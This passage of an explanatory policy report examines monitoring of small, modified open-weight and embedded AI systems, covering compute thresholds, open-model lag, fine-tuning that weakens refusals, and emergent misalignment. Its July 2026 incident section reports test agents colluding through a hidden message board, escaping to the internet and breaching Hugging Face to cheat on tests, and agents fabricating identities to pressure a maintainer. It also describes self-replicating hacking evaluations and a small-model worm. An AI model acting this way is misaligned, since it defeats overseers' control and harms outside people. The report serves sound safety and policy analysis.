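# Monitoring risk from small, cheap and widely deployed AI systems

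## What counts as the long tail of AI systems, and which rules pass it by?

Monitoring AI risk means gathering information about what AI systems do and how they affect people, so that someone can act when things go wrong. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, which a handful of companies train at great expense. The long tail consists of the many other AI systems, each of which is cheap or limited in reach.

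The focus on the frontier is deliberate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second *International AI Safety Report* to risks that arise "at the frontier of AI capabilities", although the 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy and copyright. California's legislators made a similar choice in Senate Bill 53, their 2025 law on frontier AI. In its opening findings, they wrote that they wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

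Three made-up but ordinary systems illustrate the long tail. The first is a stuffed bear that chats with children. The second is a language model that runs on an insurance company's own server and drafts replies to customers. It has 8 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The company downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, and fine-tuned it by training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case old correspondence. The third is a phone app that turns typed descriptions into pictures, using an open-weight image model stored on the phone.

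Small, cheap, modified, embedded and below the legal threshold are separate properties of an AI system. The bear is cheap and has AI embedded in it, but it may contain only a microphone, a speaker and a connection to a frontier model in a data centre. The insurer's model is small and modified, but the project around it may have been expensive. An open-weight model can be any size. Quantization, which stores parameters at lower precision, lets a large model run on cheaper hardware without changing how many parameters it has or how much computing was used to train it.

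Grouping these systems by the source of the oversight problem is more useful than grouping them by size, and it gives three groups. Small models go unnoticed because the rules target large training runs. Modified open-weight models are made by fine-tuning an existing model, merging it with another, quantizing it or changing it in some similar way. They raise the question of who is responsible for a model once its original developer no longer controls it. Products with AI built in can do harm even when the model inside is among the most closely monitored in the world. The groups overlap. The insurer's model belongs to the first two, and the phone app is a product that may well contain a small model.

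Responsibility also splits among several parties. The developer trains a model. A downstream developer modifies it or builds a product on it, as the toymaker does. A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use. The insurer is both a downstream developer and a deployer, which is common for companies that run their own models.

### Counting training compute

Lawmakers who want to single out frontier models need a test that a company can apply early, ideally before training. They have mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip computes, would then be the car's speed. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law or policy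 places duties on a model's developer.

For most language models a short formula comes close enough. The version in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model takes in text. The six has a simple origin. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the network, to find out how each parameter ought to change, takes about four more. The formula holds for "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

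Suppose the original developer of the insurer's model trained its 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Then

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

If the insurer fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens, roughly the length of several hundred novels, that added

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^8) = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

The second figure is 150,000 times smaller than the first. Common shortcuts that adjust only a small fraction of the parameters cost less still.

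Image models need another method, which the European Commission also sets out. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, the developer of an unnamed image generator with a billion parameters used 200,000 chip-hours. Assuming a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The phone app could plausibly use a model like this.

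A small model can take more compute to train than a larger one if its developer trains it on enough text. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.3 × 10^23. Training compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that, for a widely used system, the compute used to answer users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, and no training threshold counts it.

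Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it to imitate a larger "parent" model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they don't have to count the compute used to train the parent. They must count the compute used to generate training text that isn't publicly accessible, but that is normally a much smaller amount. So a small model can owe part of its ability to a very large training run that isn't included in its own compute total.

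### The legal lines in late 2026

Four lines matter most for the tail. The right-hand column shows where the insurer's model falls.

| Line | Training compute | The 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose AI model (indicative) | more than 10^23 FLOP | about 7 times above |
| EU: modifier becomes a provider (indicative) | more than a third of the original model's compute, here 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | the fine-tuning is 50,000 times too small |
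| EU: presumption of systemic risk | more than 10^25 FLOP | about 14 times below |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act: frontier model | more than 10^26 FLOP | about 139 times below |

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026. The Act gives no numerical threshold for "general-purpose", so the Commission set one that covers models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose that figure because it is typical of a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. It raised the figure to this level after a public consultation because it decided that the models below it were mostly academic and non-profit research projects that the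 Act was not meant to cover.

The threshold is a rule of thumb with exceptions in both directions. A model below it still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech or forecasts the weather does not count, even if many hospitals or airports rely on it. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

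A developer whose model is over 10^23 mostly has to do paperwork. A "provider", the Act's word for whoever places a model on the market under its own name, must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases the model under a genuinely free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative in the Union. It must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. None of these duties requires a provider to test the model for dangerous behaviour or to find out what happens after release.

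Those obligations begin at 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Providers must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, and an open licence no longer exempts them from any obligations. Providers can challenge the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Act can therefore cover an unusually dangerous small model, but only if somebody notices the model first.

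Under the Commission's rule, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. The insurer would have had to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens, and it used 100 million. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. The lower fallback is almost 7,000 times the compute the insurer used. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking. A company that does meet it with an ordinary model has to document only its own changes.

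In principle, the test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only a proxy for that. One weakness of this proxy is that the amount of compute used does not show how the modification affected the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and other measures meant to stop a model from doing harm.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

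California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's upper one. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

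The definition of a "frontier developer" refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. It reads most naturally as excluding a firm that downloads a very large open-weight model and modifies it cheaply, even though the model itself is over the threshold. The legislators also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. From 2027 a state department will review the definitions every year, but its brief is to keep them focused on the frontier, so the threshold is more likely to rise than fall as the frontier advances.

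New York has largely copied California. Its RAISE Act originally defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million in total, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It replaced those tests with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The official text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models, including over the internet, are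 not frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

That describes the toymaker. If the bear relies on a frontier model, the model's developer has duties under EU and California law, and soon under New York law, while the company that decided to put the model in front of small children has none under the two state laws. It may have some under the EU's separate rules for AI systems. But the Act leaves minimal-risk systems unregulated, and the European Parliament's timeline puts the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products at 2 August 2028, after a 2026 amendment postponed them. The phone app's image model is so close to the 10^23 threshold that the 30% margin of error the Commission allows in compute estimates could put it on either side.

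### Three ways to miss a risk

Harm in the tail can go unnoticed because nobody has a legal duty to look for it or because nobody is able to. Even when people do see it, their observations may never reach a record that others can use.

The insurer could read every reply its model drafts, but it has no duty to do so, at least under the model rules based on compute thresholds. Reporting rules specific to AI are limited everywhere. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that as of May 2026 only the EU, California and, from 2027, New York had such rules, and that most of the world's AI deployments fell outside all of them.

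Open weights are the main reason developers can't see how their models are used. The bear sends a child's question to a data centre, where the model's developer can in principle inspect the exchange, although it may not know that a child is talking. The developer of the phone app's image model sees nothing when the app draws a picture. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) add, in discussing New York's law, that open weights hinder developers from observing the incidents their models cause. They cite a demonstration from June 2026 in which researchers at the University of Toronto used publicly available models, running locally, to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread from device to device. A worm like that would leave no trace in a model company's logs. Outsiders also often can't tell which model a product contains. An AI bill of materials,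 a machine-readable list of the models, data and software inside a product, would help if manufacturers supplied one.

Harm can also go unrecorded for mundane reasons. A parent hears the bear give a child dangerous advice, takes out the batteries and asks the shop for a refund. If the child acted on the advice and was hurt, this is an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Unless a journalist reports it, it will probably never enter a public database. Mengesha and colleagues note that these databases, which draw on news reports, hold only a fraction of AI harms and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. They also warn against reading sparse data as absence of harm. Even a good count of incidents would need a figure for exposure, meaning how often the harm could have occurred, such as the number of conversations children had with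 the bear.

Post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and studying information about an AI system after it goes into use, must overcome all three obstacles, and fixing one may not fix another. If California extended its reporting duty to whoever trained the 8-billion-parameter model, that developer would have almost nothing to report, because the model now runs on an insurer's server that the developer cannot see. The toymaker, by contrast, may have a full archive of conversations that no one has ever asked for.

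## Does training compute still show which models are dangerous?

It would be reasonable not to monitor the insurer's model and the talking bear if training compute reliably identified the models that most need monitoring. There is a good case that it does, or at least that no other measure available in advance identifies them as well.

### The case for a compute threshold

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists. Tests of ability require a working model, and by then the company may already be using it internally. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, wants regulators to use these tests more, but admits that they require a lot of expertise, go out of date quickly and give dishonest developers a reason to make a model do badly on purpose.

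Nobody reaches the highest compute thresholds by accident. Each chip in the European Commission's example performs about 150 trillion operations a second in practice. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 185 million chip-hours, or two and a half months on 100,000 of these chips. Newer chips are faster, but the cost still rules out nearly all universities, start-ups and insurance companies. A threshold at that level exempts them without anyone having to examine them individually.

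A compute threshold can also serve as a filter that selects a few models for closer study. It doesn't have to be right about which models are dangerous, because the tests determine that. If it flags a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary evaluations. Without a filter, somebody would have to choose among thousands of candidates. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open language models from a single online leaderboard. Testing even one ability thoroughly takes work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model attempts the attack ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

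According to the early-warning argument, watching the frontier also protects people from the tail of smaller models. New dangerous abilities have tended to appear first in the largest models. AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023, and the best performers have always been closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Developers rarely publish how much compute these models took, but the models come from the companies with the biggest training budgets. In April 2026 two of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in ability AISI had seen. Open-weight models have so far reached each level months after the closed ones. AISI regards those months as time for defenders to fix weaknesses using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

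### The test incidents of July 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are the best recent evidence for the early-warning argument. In the first, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models had reduced safeguards and ran inside isolated virtual computers as agents, carrying out long series of steps without a person directing each one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal server, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

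The agents were mostly trying to cheat by searching for the answers to their test questions, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but carried on because the published grading rules suggested that an answer alone would not count. OpenAI's own version of the grader checked only the answer, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

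The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, "comparable in scale" to its GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports using training compute to identify dangerous models, because a rule based on sales or user numbers would have missed the model, which had no customers. Any compute threshold that covers GPT-5.6 Sol would very probably cover this model too.

The second incident took place at AISI itself, whose *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into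 an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. These rates are easy to overinterpret. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. And even if the other five models had shared GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of one run in 35, there would have been more than a one-in-four chance of seeing no such actions in 44 runs. The test conditions also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution, although some agents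 went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed.

Evaluators are also more likely to find problems in the models they test most, and nearly two-thirds of the runs went to just two models. Still, the early-warning argument held up fairly well over the summer. Very capable models did something new and alarming, and specialists found and published it. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta also said their models had broken into real systems during testing. OpenAI expects many other models, "including open-source ones", to reach comparable capabilities soon.

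The warning was nearly missed. In late May, an OpenAI team had already noticed an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related server outage in early July didn't grasp the significance of these findings, so they cleared the server and let the tests resume. Early warning from frontier models helps only if someone recognises it, which may not happen even at a company that employs many specialists to do so.

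### How quickly smaller models catch up

Puri measured how fast abilities move into smaller models, using leaderboard data from six standard tests, including mathematics, science questions and following instructions. For each date and average score, Puri looked at the models that had beaten that score and found the size that a quarter of them were below, so that one unusual result would not decide the figure. The size required for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

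The data are old for this field. The top score on the leaderboard was 52%, and the newest models on it from Meta's Llama family date from late 2024. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to do well on these tests.

A more important difficulty for thresholds is that Puri measured the size of models, which is a poor guide to training compute, as the European Commission's examples showed. A model with 80 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The insurer's model is ten times smaller, but its original developer used only a quarter less compute because it trained the model on far more text. Training data per parameter has grown about threefold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the research group's running list of its findings. Part of the trend that Puri found may therefore reflect developers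 using compute differently, and a training threshold would still count that compute. The hardware on which people can run the finished model has clearly changed.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are more directly useful. The lag is the time since a closed model first performed as well as today's best open one. AISI, Epoch AI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, have all published comparisons.

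| Model | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading open-weight models since January 2026 | general | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight, June 2026 | general | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight, June 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight, August 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
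| Models that run on one gaming GPU | general | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI, August 2025 |

Only the last row concerns small models. A GPU is the type of chip that runs most AI models, and the one in that row is a gaming graphics card that cost less than $2,500. The row's estimate is the oldest in the table, and Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks. The other rows cover open-weight models of any size. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on open-weight policy, reports that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators are about 400 times larger than others.

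Even so, the gap is clearly narrowing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that the general gap had narrowed since January 2025. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a top-end laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model's score on one widely used index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's memory stayed the same.

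OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The leading models all scored within five points of the estimate for human experts, so the test may no longer have been hard enough to separate them.

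If the estimates are right, a downloadable equivalent follows a frontier model by about half a year, and something similar can run on a gaming PC after perhaps a year. If the lag in hacking ability stays the same, open-weight models will match the closed models of July 2026 around the start of 2027. That assumption is very uncertain, and AISI cautions that its measurements can't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

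### What small models can already do

Some harms don't require a frontier model. Puri estimated how much computing a small model would need to produce the same volume of text, images or speech as in four real cases. These included the emails that tricked the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti out of more than $46 million in 2015, and the 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on Brexit. A high-end Apple desktop chip, or an older data-centre chip that US export controls don't cover, could handle most of the estimated workloads.

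These simulations estimate the volume of output. Puri didn't test whether anyone would fall for it, and based the text estimates on two small models that were already old, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the campaigns. Some evidence supports the idea, such as an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones.

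The simulated harms also mostly differ from the catastrophes that California's lawmakers had in mind when they set their threshold. Training compute could be a good guide to which models are capable of a catastrophe even if it is useless for identifying the models people use to blackmail teenagers with faked nude photographs.

Lowering the threshold would not help much. Puri compared the campaigns with ordinary uses of AI, such as transcribing a day of calls at a call centre with 20 staff, screening the email of a company with 1,000 employees and predicting the structures of 559 proteins. Puri concludes that every one of these uses takes more computing than any of the campaigns, which seems too strong. At two operations per parameter for each token, the smallest phishing campaign in the simulation, with 2,500 emails of 100 tokens from a 2-billion-parameter model, would need about 10^15 operations,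 at least ten times Puri's figure for the call centre. But a lower threshold still would not separate the two groups, because the protein predictions take far more computing than the smallest phishing campaign.

Nearly all of these figures are for the computing used to run models. They are direct evidence against limits on access to chips or cloud computing, but evidence against training thresholds only by analogy. The analogy is a good one because a fraudster and the insurer could download the same model, and any training threshold, however low, would apply equally to both copies.

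Small models can also power attacks much more serious than fraud. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Toronto computer worm built around an open-weight language model that runs on a single GPU. In 15 week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. The researchers did not try to conceal its activity, and they have restricted access to the code. Evaluators had previously judged models of this size too weak for such attacks.

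A well-defended network would probably have stopped more of the copies, and building the worm took a team of specialists. The experiment is evidence of what a small model can do when skilled people use it, which a threshold based on training compute does not account for.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tests large and small models in much the same way. Each model had to break into a poorly protected server and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there.

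| Model | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | closed | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | closed | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | closed | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | closed | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | open-weight, two GPUs | 19% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | open-weight, one GPU | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | open-weight, one GPU | 13% |
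| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | open-weight, one GPU | 33% |

The best single-GPU model did as well as GPT-5.4, but with only 48 runs for the former and 36 for the latter, either model's true success rate could be anywhere from just over 20% to almost 50%. The rates exclude runs in which a model refused. The open and closed models also used different supporting software, and the target had a single easy flaw and no other defences.

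A model with 27 billion parameters beat one with 122 billion in this table, but that doesn't show that training compute has stopped mattering. The larger model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for any one token, while the smaller one uses all of them, so the smaller one would have taken more compute to train on the same amount of text. The two 35-billion-parameter models are a better comparison because they have the same design and size and are one generation apart. Only the newer one ever succeeded.

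In the table, Claude Opus 4.5 is the first model to succeed in more than a handful of runs, and by May 2026 a single-GPU model succeeded twice as often. That would have been about six months' notice, but Air and colleagues published all the results together, so their tests gave no advance warning. Such a warning is also of little use in forecasting the tail if frontier developers no longer act on it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier of protection, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

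### What training compute leaves out

How capable a model is in practice depends on several things besides its training, starting with how much computing the user is willing to spend. The simplest way to spend more is to try again. Suppose a model solves some task in 5% of attempts, and the user can tell when it has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

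1 − 0.95^n

which is 64% for 20 attempts and 95% for 60. Hacking suits this approach because a break-in either works or doesn't. In reality attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks some necessary piece of knowledge will fail every time. But repetition is cheap. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI estimated a cost of $0.28 per task for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the price of one attempt with the closed model, a user gets about 45 with the open one.

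A model can also spend longer on a single attempt by generating more intermediate reasoning before it acts. Training compute totals don't include this or any other computing used to run the model. OpenAI reports that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. The agents also pooled their discoveries, which combined the computing of test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

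Tools matter because none of the agents at AISI could have contacted a stranger without an internet connection. The software around a model also matters. It gives the model instructions and information, stores its notes and carries out its commands. Guan and colleagues credit such software with making up for much of what their small model lacked. Engineers can improve this software for years without adding to the model's training compute.

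Extra training counts towards a model's total compute, but the total doesn't show what the training achieved. The Chinese company Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and said that every gain came from post-training, the later stages in which a developer trains a base model for particular kinds of work. Z.ai's announcement, which noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes, described the model's hacking abilities as "emergent" in its title. A regulator looking only at the compute figures could hardly have predicted those abilities.

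Frontier models benefit from all of these things too. Given the same tools and budget, the model with more training compute will usually still perform better, especially against others of its own generation, so compute is probably still a decent way to rank models from the same year. A fixed compute threshold can also predict quite well who will reach a new ability first. But it can't identify everyone who has that ability a year later, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

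### How far a warning carries

Tests of frontier models predict fairly well what other models will be able to do, but they are a much weaker guide to what a particular copy will do in a particular deployment.

One reason is that other people can modify an open-weight model. A company that keeps its model closed can assess it as customers will use it, with its instructions, refusals and monitoring in place. The same assessment of an open-weight model wouldn't show what the model could do after others change it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should judge such a model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it through fine-tuning. An open model might then be too dangerous even with a test score that would be acceptable for a closed one.

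A model's behaviour also depends on the setting. The agents at AISI had an open internet connection, no filters and sometimes a misleading prompt, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the same behaviour is elsewhere. Using such a test to predict behaviour in an ordinary product is even harder. A model's skill at breaking into a server doesn't indicate what a stuffed bear running on it will tell a four-year-old who asks about the bottles under the sink. That depends on the toymaker's instructions and on the child, and the developer's tests of the model included neither.

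A modification can also cause trouble without being hostile. *Beyond the Binary* warns that small, seemingly harmless changes can make an open-weight model behave in ways nobody wanted, and that standard evaluations often miss this. For example, fine-tuning a model on an insurance company's old letters would seem harmless to almost anyone.

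## What happens to safeguards when others modify and redistribute a model?

The insurer's model refused dangerous requests when its original developer released it. It may no longer do so now that the insurer has fine-tuned it on old letters, and the insurer has probably never checked. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, suspect that most well-meaning developers don't know that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Other people remove safeguards on purpose, and often say so in the model's name.

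These safeguards are mostly refusals that a developer trains into the model. Companies that keep their models closed also run separate filters that check requests and answers. A developer can supply filters with an open-weight model too, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who downloads the model can easily switch them off.

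### How harmless training weakens refusals

Late in training, developers usually teach a chat model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same parameters so that the model imitates a new set of examples more closely. The insurer's letters contain thousands of helpful answers and no such refusals. Fine-tuning measures only how closely the model matches the letters, so it favors changes that improve the match even if they weaken the refusals.

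Researchers disagree about why refusals are so easily damaged. Some think refusals depend on a small part of the model's parameter space, which training for almost any new task can overwrite, but others dispute that safety and ability are so separate. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists other suggested causes, including a few unusual training examples and overly aggressive training settings. It argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that safeguards last longer when the original safety training used material unlike the later fine-tuning data. The insurer can't use that finding unless the developer publishes its safety training data.

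*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that training on medical, legal or programming data can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse, even if the data contain nothing harmful. A clinic that tested only its assistant's medical knowledge could easily miss the change. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school mathematics substantially reduced the safety of models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, though less than training on harmful material did.

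According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), only about 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards, and content filters can't catch them because they contain nothing harmful. The insurer used far more text, but still far too little to fall under the EU's rule for modifiers.

Researchers trained those models themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) looked at models the public shares. On Hugging Face, they found about 2,700 modified versions of four popular base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They shortlisted well-documented ones and tested 14 models from two of the four families, including the two originals, on 15 public benchmarks. The average safety score among the Llama models was 4.9 points below the original's 55.8 out of 100, while the average among the Qwen models was 0.7 points above the original's.

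The Llama average overstates the effect of fine-tuning because it includes Meta's raw model, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant and scored 17.5 points lower. The average drop for the remaining seven models is about 3.1 points, and most of that comes from one derivative that lost 14.2 points. The other six ranged from 5.7 points worse to 6.2 points better.

The Qwen models instead became more likely to refuse harmless requests, by 20 points on average. One scored 18 points higher on safety but 30 points lower on answering harmless questions, so it had largely become less willing to answer anything.

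The score is also a rough measure. A Llama derivative whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points, and the three AI judges that graded the answers all agreed on just 22% of them. Han and Takahashi didn't choose the models at random and included some deliberately unsafe ones, so their averages can't show how common the problem is among the 2,700. The averages do suggest that a large drop in safety is far from inevitable.

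### Bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training

A model that has lost its refusals does harmful things when a user asks. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task behaves badly on unrelated subjects without being asked to. Researchers first saw this in OpenAI's GPT-4o. After training only on insecure code, the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and spoke in favour of wiping out humanity.

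Further training can also make small models misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters originally gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. These were most common on questions about safety, but the version trained on wrong career advice also gave misaligned answers to questions about everyday relationships.

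In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 13 such datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They scored each model from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible result. Size made no clear difference. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.22, one with 14 billion scored 0.57 and one with 70 billion scored 0.31. The two newest models had the lowest scores, 0.08 and 0.001, although the training method may have had less effect on the model that scored 0.001 because of that model's unusual design. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset.

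Domingues and colleagues also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. Training on the insurer's ordinary letters is therefore unlikely to cause emergent misalignment, although it may still weaken refusals. Training on an archive full of bad advice would be more worrying.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) is more reassuring about small models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. Training data explains part of the difference from the results of Domingues and colleagues. When they used insecure code, it had no measurable effect on the eight questions that most earlier studies relied on, and only a modest effect on their broader test. But the two studies still disagree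 about size, because Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger link with size when they switched to medical data. Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70 billion parameters, so they could have missed a jump in misalignment among the largest models.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Knowing when to stop requires testing for misalignment during training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that models behaved worst on questions that resembled their training data, which suggests including such questions in the tests.

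### Smaller files, different refusals

Most people who run a model on a laptop or phone use a quantized copy. A 4-bit copy rounds each parameter to one of 16 values, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its original size. The rounding makes little difference to the model's ability, which is usually all that people test.

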